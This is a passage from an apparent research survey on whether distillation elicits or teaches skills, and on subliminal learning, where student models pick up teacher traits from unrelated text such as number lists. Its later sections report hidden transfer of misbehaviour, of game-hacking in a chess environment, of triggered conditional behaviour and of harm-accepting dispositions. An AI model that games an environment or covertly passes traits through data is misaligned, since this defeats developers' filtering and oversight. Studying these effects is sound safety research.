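*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) provides the most striking support for the first premise. Using reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in a 7-billion-parameter model raised its GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. The size of the gain depends on the starting score. In another of the paper's evaluations, the model scored 88.2% before the 13 numbers were trained and 91.8% after. Harder tests give better evidence. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training the 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3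 to 50.1, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters.

Small changes did much less, however, in supervised training, which includes distillation on a teacher's text. When Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers to predict written solutions, the model reached 83% on GSM8K, and with 120 numbers it reached 84%. They estimate that supervised training needs changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the many details in a written solution that don't affect the answer, such as its wording, which the student also has to learn. The reward in reinforcement learning depends only on whether the answer was right.

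The premise holds in a weaker form. Supervised training worked best with at least a million trained parameters, which is still a tiny part of the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

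### One vector for every input

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested small changes much more widely, on 18 models and 26 benchmarks. They trained a *steering vector* for each layer, which is a fixed vector added to the activations at every position, whatever the input. On the 17 benchmarks that test knowledge and reasoning, average accuracy was 0.746 with steering vectors, 0.745 with LoRA and 0.620 with neither. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the steering vectors have about 40,000 trained parameters and LoRA has 9.2 million.

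The researchers also took trained LoRAs apart. Where LoRA adds a matrix ΔW to the weights, it adds ΔWz to the result, z being the activation the matrix receives. If μ is the average of z over many inputs, then

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

The term ΔWμ is the same for every input, while ΔW(z − μ) varies. Gröger and colleagues ran the models with only the shared part, and then with the shared part removed:

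| Benchmarks | Gain kept with only the shared part | Gain kept without it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits, such as answering in French | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations, such as returning the last word | 92% | 57% |
| 2 arbitrary mappings, such as a table from letters to unrelated words | 74% | 26% |

They conclude that the untrained model already has the expertise and that training pushes the model into a state where it uses it. The table supports this only in part. On the knowledge and reasoning tasks, models kept most of the gain even without the shared part, and two other ways of removing it left 75% and 84% of the gain. So the constant push is enough, but LoRA doesn't depend on it. The mappings are a bigger problem for the conclusion. The models could only have learned them during training, yet the shared part alone kept 74% of the gain, so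 a high figure in that column isn't enough by itself to show that a model had an ability before training.

These experiments tested fine-tuning in general, so applying their results to distillation is an inference. The model learned the 17 tasks from labelled datasets and the traits from its own answers to a prompt describing the trait, so no stronger teacher was involved. In all 17 tasks the model picks a label or an option, so some of the gain probably came from learning how to answer. On DBpedia, where the model has to name the topic of an article, average accuracy rose from 51% to 98%. None of the tasks requires a long solution like those in R1's traces.

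Another of the paper's experiments is closer to distillation. The researchers took early versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, saved during pretraining, and trained them on answers from the finished model. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could make the model write in about 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while fixed vectors did so in fewer than ten. After 105 billion tokens, the two methods did almost equally well. This would make sense if LoRA gave the early model something it lacked, while the vectors worked only once pretraining had supplied it. However, the test checked only which script the model used and whether the text was repetitive, not whether the answers made sense.

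### What a small change can hold

A vector that ignores the input can hold a fair amount of new content, which weakens the second premise, that a small change cannot hold a skill. Gröger and colleagues trained their vectors on tables of arbitrary pairs and found that the vectors could store about 200 entries. The models answered 216 entries correctly when the table had 300, but only 115 when it had 500.

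Testing on new cases separates stored answers from a general ability. After training on 8 of the 26 letters in a table, models with the fixed vectors correctly answered 28% of prompts with letters they had seen and 0.1% of the rest. With the traits, training on 32 examples produced 83% of the gain from 80 examples, measured on instructions that appeared in neither set, so those models had learned more than a list of answers. But newly acquired skills can generalise too, as branching did for Tang and Yang's students, so generalisation alone doesn't show whether a student already had the ability.

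The premise looks safer for a change of 26 bytes, but how much the student can learn from so few bytes depends on what it already knows. The words "add the rates" take up 13 bytes, and a student that can already convert hours into rates and add fractions might need nothing more to solve pump problems it used to fail. Whether that counts as a new skill is partly a matter of definition. A tiny change shows that the student already had the parts of the skill, but it may never have combined them.

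Donoway and colleagues measure this more directly, by how much information the student takes in. Let Lᵢ be the student's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and let L be its average loss on new examples once training is over. Their excess description length is

Σ (Lᵢ − L), summed over the training examples

A loss measured in bits is the length of the message needed to give the student the right answer. Suppose two students both start at 7 bits per answer and end at 1. The first needs 7 bits, then 4, then 2, and 1 from then on, so its total excess above its final loss is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, and its excess is about 3,000 bits. Both have the same scores before and after training, but elicitation explains the first student's improvement much better than the second's.

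*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models and reports that a few bits from a single example can unlock a large part of a model's best performance. It finds different patterns for elicitation and teaching. However, as Donoway and colleagues discuss, learning the format of an answer also causes a quick early drop in loss, so a student that has only learned to put its answer in the right place can at first look like one that has recovered a hidden skill.

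### Problems the original model does not solve

Comparing which problems a model can solve before and after distillation tests the conclusion more directly. Yue and colleagues did this mainly for reinforcement learning. Trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given enough attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning seemed to make models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but somewhat less able to solve the hardest ones.

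Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student of R1 with the model it started from, and the student scored well above it at every k they tested. They concluded that R1's traces had given the student new ways of reasoning. They compared only one pair of models, however, and could not show what in the traces caused the improvement.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student. Given 256 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, the student solved 70.0%, compared with 56.7% for the original model. Doubling the original's attempts to 512 did not raise its score. The gap is only four problems, though. The researchers saw a similar gap on the 50 problems from the MATH benchmark that the original model found hardest.

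Kim and colleagues then trained their own student to find out why. Its teacher was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and the training problems were ones the original model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. They expected this to pass on the teacher's way of reasoning but no new knowledge. The student's accuracy on MATH rose from 60% to 68%, but as the number of attempts (k) grew, the original model caught up and sometimes overtook it. Of 18 problems that the original had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, this student never solved seven, and DeepSeek's student never solved two. The researchers conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when the teacher also passes on new knowledge.

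The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The original model had solved 97.2% of the 7,500 training problems at least once, so the filter removed only about 210 of them. DeepSeek's student learned from 800,000 samples, while the other student had at most about 29,000 solutions, from a different teacher. Any of these differences could explain why only one student became able to solve new problems. "Knowledge" is also a loose term here, since a solution can contain a method the student lacks even when the student sometimes gets the answer right. Tang and Yang's skilled teacher knew no facts that its students lacked, and they still learned to branch. A better test would give two students equal numbers of solutions from the same teacher, with one student learning from problems the original model could solve and the other from problems it could not.

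Another experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that distillation can raise accuracy substantially without expanding the set of problems a model can solve. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on correct solutions from a copy that had gone through reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts, the copy solved no more problems than the original did, but the student's test accuracy rose from 62.6% to 74.2%, almost matching the copy's 74.8%. A control student, trained on the original model's own correct solutions, reached only 63.4%. This looks like elicitation if judged by which problems the model could solve. Kim and colleagues argue that the copy's solutions were still better than any the original produced, so a student may learn a new method without being able to solve any new problems.

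### Students that outperform their teachers

A teacher can't pass on an ability it doesn't have, so a student that outperforms its teacher looks like a clear case of elicitation. This happens in *weak-to-strong training*, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that when a model at the level of GPT-4 learns only from the labels of one at the level of GPT-2, it can make up much of the difference in performance between the two. On the elicitation view, the strong model can already do the task, and the labels, despite their errors, are good enough to show it which task to do.

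But a student can also beat its teacher without knowing anything in advance. Earlier explanations relied on the student having some advantage over the teacher, such as greater capacity, stronger limits on overfitting, or training that stops before the student absorbs all the teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* studies simple linear models in which the student has none of these advantages. It has the same capacity as the teacher and trains by the same rule until it fits the labels exactly. However, the limited number of labelled examples prevents the student from copying the teacher completely.

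For example, suppose the correct rule is y = x₁, and the teacher has learned y = 0.9x₁ + 0.5x₂. The student starts with zero weights and sees one example, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.1, which the teacher labels 0.95. The student learns the smallest weights that fit this label, about 0.94 and 0.09, which are much closer to the truth than the teacher's. The teacher's main error is its weight on x₂, but x₂ is small in this example, so that error adds only 0.05 to the label. If x₂ had dominated the example, the student would have ended up worse than the teacher. The effect therefore depends on the examples varying mostly in the ways that matter for the task.

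The student's advantage can be large. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed a somewhat richer kind of regression and proved that, as the amount of data grows, the student's error can shrink at the best possible rate even when the teacher's does not shrink at all. These students have no pretraining to draw on, so a student's lead over its teacher does not prove elicitation.

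Recent practical work tries to keep the teacher's mistakes out of the training data. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses examples with known answers to train a small network that predicts, from the teacher's internal activations, whether each of the teacher's labels is right. The strong student then trains only on the labels that the network rates most reliable. The paper pairs teachers of around 1 billion parameters with students of up to 14 billion and describes the method as near-lossless. Some of the student's lead over the teacher presumably comes from this filtering, which relies on correct answers that neither model supplied.

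For large pretrained models, elicitation still seems the more likely explanation for much of the gain, because their pretraining data usually included the task in some form. Researchers could check by measuring how often the strong model solves each problem before it is trained on the teacher's labels. They could also train a control student on labels with as many mistakes as the teacher's, but placed at random. If the control did equally well, the student's advantage would not depend on any property of the weak teacher except its accuracy.

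## Traits and skills carried by unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's text even though the text is unrelated to that trait. Usually the text resembles what the student learns from it, as when solved problems teach mathematics or chatty answers teach a chatty style. But if a teacher is instructed to love owls and writes only lists of numbers, a student trained on those lists may start to name the owl as its favourite animal. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), students in the original study chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

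### The basic experiment

The experiment has six steps, which van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, carried out with models whose weights are public:

1. A system prompt such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time" turns a model into the teacher.
2. The teacher receives short lists of numbers and continues each with up to ten more. It does this 30,000 times.
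3. A filter removes every reply that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. A fresh copy of the original model, the student, trains on these lists through a LoRA of rank 8. Its training data leave out the instruction about owls.
5. A control student trains in the same way on lists that the original model wrote without the instruction.
6. Both students answer neutral questions about their favourite animal.

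With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, students generally named their teacher's animal more often than the control student did, but they named some animals, including elephants, dogs and tigers, less often after training on those teachers' numbers. Effects were larger for politicians than for animals. The student of a Trump-loving teacher named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Mistral's Ministral-8B hardly changed. The training also disrupted how Qwen answered. In the animal tests, only about half of its replies named a single animal as the question asked, compared with about 99% for the control student.

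A simple classifier trained by van der Weijden and colleagues could barely tell the trait teacher's lists from control lists, scoring 0.53 on a measure where guessing scores 0.50. The lists still contain information about the animal. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for a system prompt that would make the original model likely to write a given set of numbers. In 18 of 20 runs, the prompt they found named the right animal. They treat the experiment as context distillation in which the training questions are unrelated to the instruction.

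### Ruling out leaks and imitation

A careless filter could produce a similar result. If a teacher model that prefers cats used a word such as "purr" and the filter missed it, the student would simply be learning from a hint. Lists of numbers leave less room for hints, though some numbers have associations. Gisler and colleagues note that in the original study, misaligned teachers passed on their misbehaviour through numbers even after the researchers removed the numbers with negative associations. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, found that animal preferences also pass through seven new tasks unrelated in meaning to the animals.

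Gisler and colleagues ran a stricter test with ordinary sentences. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words linked to the animal. When the teacher loved dolphins, students trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles, only two to three points for elephants and wolves, and indistinguishable from chance for owls.

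They then replaced the neutral sentences with insults, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The gain was still 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles, although the insults should have weakened the effect if the student was learning from what the sentences meant. Merely mentioning dolphins didn't explain the gain, because a control student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, close to the original model's 31.8%. The researchers read the paraphrases that another judging model flagged as suspect, and found that the dolphin-loving teacher had softened or reversed the insult in only about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases. However, they did no broader human check of how faithful the paraphrases were. The insults themselves also had no measurable effect on the control students, so the experiment doesn't show what would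 happen if the text strongly discouraged the preference.

Other experiments fall between subliminal learning and imitation. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) describes how normal-looking text passed positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City or Stalin to models from other families. According to Gisler and colleagues, the filtered text still contained associations with the subject, so the student models may have learned partly from its meaning.

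### Related traits arrive together

Unrelated data seem to transfer the topic of a teacher's preference more reliably than whether the teacher likes or dislikes it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated an animal or colour. Students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, and students of the cat-hating teacher did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson. Students of the crimson-loving teacher named it as their favourite 65% of the time and students of the crimson-hating teacher only 3%, though even the second group gave crimson a higher probability than the original model did.

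Neighbouring topics can come along too. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained a separate student for each of 30 colours, 30 animals and 30 cities, and measured how every possible answer changed, not only the one the teacher favoured. Their measure of the change is

log [probability of the answer after training / probability before], averaged over ten questions

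A teacher that preferred emerald could raise its student's probability of answering "green" by more than that of "emerald". In the most extreme example, the teacher preferred vermilion. Its student was more than 50,000 times as likely as a control student to answer "red", about 500 times as likely to answer "scarlet" and only 1.2 times as likely to answer "vermilion". The factor for "red" could be this large only because the control student gave that answer almost no probability. During training, the probabilities of all the reddish colours first rose together, and those of "red" and "scarlet" later rose more than the others.

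Across 900 tests with different models and kinds of data, the teacher's own trait gained the most about 25% of the time. Each test ranked 30 answers, so a random order would put that trait first only 3% of the time. The transfer is therefore more specific than it may seem from the 75.3% of tests in which some other trait gained more. In 56.4% of all the tests, a trait from the same group, such as a similar colour, gained more than the teacher's own.

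This may explain some of the cases in van der Weijden and colleagues' experiments where a preference for an animal seemed not to transfer, since the students could have moved towards a related animal instead. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's known preference can therefore miss a larger change in a related one. Teachers that preferred two colours gave even less predictable results. When the two colours had opposing effects on the model's activations, the student's preference for one rose above the control student's level and its preference for the other fell below it in 58% of pairs, compared with 22% when the effects were similar.

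### A skill the student could not have had

The student already knows what owls are, and a sentence in its prompt can make it favour them. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether unrelated data can also carry a skill that the student has never had. They created a small neural network that turns four whole numbers between −50 and 50 into four others. Its 420 weights were random, so the pretraining data could not have contained this function. Their teacher, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model, learned the function from 50,000 examples.

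The teacher then wrote 250,000 continuations of short word lists and answered 10,000 general instructions. The researchers removed all text that contained digits or words from the task's prompt. They trained a student with the same original weights as the teacher on the remaining text, using soft-label distillation to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. They also removed digits, number words and task words from these probabilities, so that the student could not learn from numbers the teacher had assigned probability to but not written.

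They scored the answers with

R² = 1 − Σ(answer − correct value)² / Σ(correct value − average)²

which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for always giving the average. The table also shows the mean absolute error, for which lower is better.

| | R² | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 0.38 | 3.73 |
| Linear fit to the 50,000 examples | 0.27 | 4.48 |
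| Always giving the average | 0.00 | 5.46 |
| Student trained on sampled tokens | 0.00 | 5.88 |
| Original model with 128 examples in its prompt | – | 5.59 |
| Original model with a description of the network | – | 12.30 |

The student beat the best linear rule, so it had apparently learned some of the function's nonlinear part. But this was the best result from three random networks. On the other two, the students reached an R² of 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear fits at 0.27 and 0.26, though both beat the linear fit on at least one of the four outputs. The evidence that nonlinear structure transfers is therefore mixed. Still, all three students did much better than predicting the average would, and only the teacher could have supplied information about the function. This is clearer evidence that students acquired a skill than most distillation experiments provide, even if they acquired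 only a rough version of it.

The student trained on sampled tokens learned only the answer format. All of its answers were four whole numbers, compared with 0.1% of the original model's, but the numbers were no better than the average. With much more text, sampled tokens might have carried some of the function too.

Training on sampled tokens was enough to improve a skill the student already had weakly. The original model correctly counted how often a letter occurs in a list of about a dozen words 27.3% of the time. Always giving the same number would score 9.1%, because counts from 0 to 10 were equally common in the test. After a teacher had trained on counting, it answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student trained on those answers scored 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%. With LoRA limited to the attention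 layers of both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%. This further gain came from how the skill was stored in the weights or how the student learned, since the new teacher was slightly worse at counting than the first (95.2% against 97.6%).

The counting skill did not pass to a different base model. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano scored 9.8% before training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.5% after, while its control student scored 9.3%. Nemotron could learn to count, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%. But it started at the level of a fixed guess, so it lacked the weak counting ability that Qwen started with, and the different base model may not be the only reason the transfer failed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find some transfer of animal preferences between different small models, though weaker.

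### What prompts and steering could not match

Dubiński and colleagues also tried to produce both skills in the original model without training it. For the random function, they put 8, 32 or 128 solved examples in the system prompt. The error fell from 6.05 to 5.87 to 5.59 as the number of examples rose, but this is still worse than always giving the average. The model didn't use all the information in the examples, since a linear rule has five numbers to fit for each output and 128 examples would normally be enough to estimate them well. For letter counting, the best instruction raised accuracy from 27.3% to 29.8%, and solved examples lowered it.

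These prompts allowed only the final numbers as output, so the comparison doesn't cover prompts that let the model write out its working, which might help a great deal with counting letters. The teacher had also learned the random function from 50,000 examples, far more material than the prompts contained. The experiment shows that these short prompts cannot replace the training, but it doesn't rule out that some other prompt could convey the skill.

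A steering vector trained directly on each task came closer, but it worked on fewer kinds of input than the student did. On the random function, the vector matched the student's R² of 0.39. Adding 0.5 to every input lowered the vector's R² to 0.11 and the student's to 0.29. In letter counting, the best vector reached 48.8% accuracy. When the correct count was between 11 and 15, outside the training range, it got no answers right, while the student with attention-only LoRA got 11.1% right.

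Unrelated data can also carry conditional behaviour. Students trained on number sequences from teachers that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and on no other prompts. In a chess environment where a model can win only by hacking the game, students trained on numbers generated by a teacher that cheated tried to hack in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students.

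### Closer to ordinary distillation

Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and their tasks "somewhat artificial". They consider it realistic to train on a teacher's probabilities, but they do not consider it realistic to limit LoRA to the attention layers, which made transfer stronger. They did not test whether such transfer matters in commercial training. Developers' datasets are larger and more varied, and may overlap in meaning with the trait, which the researchers think could strengthen the effect. Gisler and colleagues note that they filtered their paraphrases more strictly than is normal, and that in normal practice a teacher's trait would probably show up openly in some of the text. A hidden signal adds the most risk when a developer has filtered the data carefully and trusts the result.

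The effect can also disappear after small changes to the set-up. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), one student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% with an empty system prompt, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Nief and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning, and conclude that the channel is unstable. Their title goes too far, though, because Tang and colleagues observed transfer under full fine-tuning in a small model.

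In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used more ordinary training data and found that a teacher's attitude to harm can pass to students along with useful knowledge. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people when these helped it reach a goal, and another to avoid them. Both copies and the unchanged model then answered the same science and knowledge questions. The researchers kept only questions that every version had answered correctly at least once, and trained students on the correct answers. The students had different base models from the teachers. Their scores on new questions in the same subjects generally improved, whichever teacher they had.

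Tang and Yen measured harm avoidance as the share of workplace scenarios in which a model gave up some progress towards its goal to avoid a stated risk to people. They repeated the experiment with on-policy distillation.

| Harm avoidance | Harm-accepting teacher | Unchanged teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student, teacher's text | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
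| Granite-4.1-8B student, teacher's text | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student, on-policy | 28.4% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B student, on-policy | 33.4% | 39.5% | 42.5% |

The students of the unchanged teacher serve as controls, and in every row the harm-accepting teacher's students scored well below them. The harm-avoiding teacher raised its students' scores less consistently, and the Qwen student gained only 0.3 points in on-policy training. A second pair of teachers, built from a Mistral model, had weaker effects, and their Granite students barely differed.

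The students showed no consistent difference in how often they complied with harmful requests. This is unsurprising, because the teachers' compliance had not changed significantly either. The special training had changed how the teachers weighed harm against a goal, and the students acquired that disposition.

This experiment is much closer to ordinary distillation than training on number lists is, but the researchers deliberately built the contrasting teachers, and a typical teacher may have a weaker disposition to pass on. The answers contained no harmful requests or refusals, but because they were normal prose, slight differences in meaning could have carried part of the effect. This would help explain why the effect reached other base models. The two teachers' students still differed when a different model paraphrased the answers before the students trained on them.

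After distillation, Tang and Yen trained the students to prefer safer answers, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. Harm avoidance rose from 31.0% to 39.3% in the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher and from 45.6% to 52.1% in the Qwen student of the unchanged teacher, so most of the gap remained. The Granite students improved much more, to 65.5% and 72.5%, and their gap shrank from about 17 points to 7. Ordinary fine-tuning on safety data backfired, leaving harm avoidance below 8% in all four students.

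## What carries the hidden signal, and between which models

Lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for owls usually affect a student model most when both models started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered subliminal learning, gave a mathematical argument for expecting this. Researchers have since looked for the signal in particular tokens and in the models' activations, and some have found transfer between models with different starting weights and architectures.

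### The shared starting point

Let θ be the student's weights and θ + d the teacher's, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let f be the student's outputs for one input, such as a request to continue a list of numbers. The Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each weight. Because d is small, the teacher's outputs for this input are approximately f + Jd.

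The student takes one training step to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. The gradient of that loss is

Jᵀ(f − (f + Jd)) = −JᵀJd

Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, so with a learning rate η the student moves by ηJᵀJd. The inner product of this step with d shows whether it leads towards the teacher:

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

A square cannot be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input. The inner product is zero only if Jd = 0, in which case the two models give the same outputs and the student does not move.

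The step can also strengthen the trait. Suppose the teacher acquired d in a single small step, d = −ε∇L, where L is a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to name owls. The student's step then changes L by about

∇L · (ηJᵀJd) = −(η/ε)‖Jd‖²

This is never positive, so training on numbers makes the student more likely to name owls too.

For example, a model could have two weights, with the first weight as its preference for owls and the sum of both as its output on number tasks. Training on owls raises the teacher's first weight by 0.2, so its number output also rises by 0.2. The student learns only from the number output, and gradient descent matches it by raising both weights by 0.1. The student gains half of the teacher's added preference for owls, plus an unrelated change in its second weight. A student with a different design, whose number output is the second weight minus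 the first, would match the same rise partly by lowering its first weight, which would weaken its preference for owls.

The argument covers one small step and does not predict the size of the effect. Real models take many steps, and J changes as the weights move. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a similar result for small networks and show that the exact guarantee fails once the teacher trains on many examples, although part of the effect persists. Language model training also usually uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step separately for each weight, and a rescaled step can move the student away from the teacher. In the basic owl experiment, the teacher is the original model with a prompt, so its weights are the same as the student's. The argument applies there only to the extent that a small change to the weights would imitate the prompt. For two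 different models there is no small d, so the argument neither predicts transfer nor rules it out.

In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) tested how close the teacher has to stay to the starting point. Their small networks have ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits. A student with the same starting weights then learned to match only the teacher's spare outputs, on images of random noise. It recognised 54.3% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

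The researchers then raised the teacher's learning rate, which moved its weights further from their starting values. At a rate of 0.001, the teacher recognised 96.2% of digits and the student 49.9%. At 0.01, the teacher still recognised 94.8%, but the student fell to 10.4%. The spare outputs held almost as much information about the digits as in a case where transfer worked (1.79 bits compared with 1.84), but the student apparently could no longer use it.

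### Looking for the signal in tokens

Zur and colleagues proposed that the signal lies in entangled tokens. A language model's last layer holds a vector for every token and scores the token by how well this vector matches the final activations. There are far more tokens than activation dimensions, so the vectors overlap, and raising one token's score also raises the scores of some others. If the vectors for "owl" and "087" overlap, a teacher told to love owls will write "087" more often, and a student that learns to do the same will give "owl" a higher probability.

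Schrodi and colleagues tested this by removing entangled tokens from the training data. Students still picked up the trait, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). Chauhan and Shah also found that, in an instruction-tuned Llama model, a prompt about loving a number raised the probability of the linked animal for 18 of 20 animals. In the base model, before instruction tuning, this happened for only one of 20, although the two models' output vectors were almost the same. Overlap in the last layer is therefore not enough to produce the link. Tang and colleagues showed that base models from other families can still learn subliminally.

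Schrodi and colleagues proposed instead that the signal lies in divergence tokens, the tokens at positions where teachers with different preferences would write different things. Suppose a teacher that prefers owls and one that prefers cats continue the same list of numbers. They may agree on most of the numbers, and those carry little information about which animal the teacher prefers. If one writes 087 where the other would write 204, that number distinguishes them. Nief and colleagues report that in Schrodi's experiments, leaving divergence tokens out of the training loss eliminated the effect.

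The result looks different with more data. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed from each example the first token where the teacher diverged from the original model, and measured how strongly students favoured the teacher's trait compared with control students.

| Training examples | All tokens | Without the first divergence token | Share of effect kept |
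|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 55% |
| 20,000 | 6.70 | 4.80 | 72% |
| 60,000 | 8.50 | 7.10 | 84% |

The omitted tokens made up less than 6% of the total, so they mattered more than average, but most of the effect survived without them. The earliest difference in each list is therefore not the main carrier once there is enough data. This result does not refute Schrodi and colleagues, because an example can contain several divergence tokens and Dong and colleagues omitted only one per example.

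The signal may also lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues tested this with Pythia-160M, a small base model, and several variants of it. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists. Then they took lists from the unbiased model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. The new lists kept no information about which number followed which, but still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer across four animals and three models.

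In OLMo, a family of larger models, the same procedure kept only 5% to 36% of the transfer of a preference for elephants. Most of the effect had also disappeared when Cloud and colleagues shuffled numbers between a teacher's lists in GPT-4.1 nano, and when Schrodi and colleagues did so in Qwen and Gemma. Number frequencies therefore seem to carry much of the signal in Pythia, while in the other models more of it seems to depend on which numbers the teacher writes after which others.

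### A vector in the activations

Token-based explanations say where the signal is in the text but not why a student that learns it starts to prefer owls. Blank and colleagues propose that the prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that training gives the student a similar vector. They define the teacher vector as

v(teacher) = average over requests x of [h(trait prompt + x) − h(neutral prompt + x)]

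where h is the original model's activations at one layer, at the marker that opens the model's reply. The requests are the ones for more numbers, so the vector comes from text that has nothing to do with animals. The student vector is the change that training made to the activations when both models have the neutral prompt:

v(student) = average over x of [h(student, neutral prompt + x) − h(original, neutral prompt + x)]

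As the student trained, the shift in its activations came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher vector. A student trained on lists from an unbiased teacher shifted in that direction only slightly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

Blank and colleagues also removed and added the vector to test whether it causes the trait, which similar directions alone don't show. When they removed the teacher vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote its lists, students trained on those lists acquired almost none of the preference, even though the teacher still had its prompt. When they removed the prompt and added the vector instead, students acquired the preference. Resetting a trained student's activations along the student vector to their original values removed more than half of the trait. Adding the student vector to the original model produced the trait without training.

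The account also predicts which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often the teacher vector made the original Qwen model name the animal, and how often a student trained on numbers named it. The two rates had a correlation of 0.752. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector never worked, and neither did subliminal learning. For peacocks, the vector worked, but the student had not learned the preference after two passes over the data; it had after ten.

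When Blank and colleagues added random vectors to teachers, the students learned these vectors from the numbers too, but their behaviour did not recognisably change. A trait appears only if the vector already means something to the model. This fits the basic experiment, where the student already knew about owls. It is harder to square with Dubiński and colleagues' finding that a student partly learned a random function from unrelated text, because that skill was new to the student.

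A single vector accounts for only part of what the prompt does. Adding the teacher vector improved the original model's predictions of the teacher's numbers by about a third as much as the cat prompt did. Tang and colleagues also found that Pythia-160M teachers whose vectors worked better passed on more of the preference. However, this link disappeared once they allowed for the strength of the teacher's own preference, which is easier to measure. Blank and colleagues studied a digit-recognition network like Chauhan and Shah's and found that training only the bias terms, the network's nearest equivalent of a steering vector, left the student near chance. Subliminal learning may therefore work differently in small networks and in language models.

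### Weak signals that add up

Each list of numbers contains very little evidence of the trait. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure it by how much more probable the trait prompt makes a response:

G = log P(response | trait prompt) − log P(response | neutral prompt)

They average the second term over several neutral prompts. G can be positive or negative for a single response. Its average over text that the biased teacher writes equals the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities with the trait prompt and with a neutral one, so it cannot be negative.

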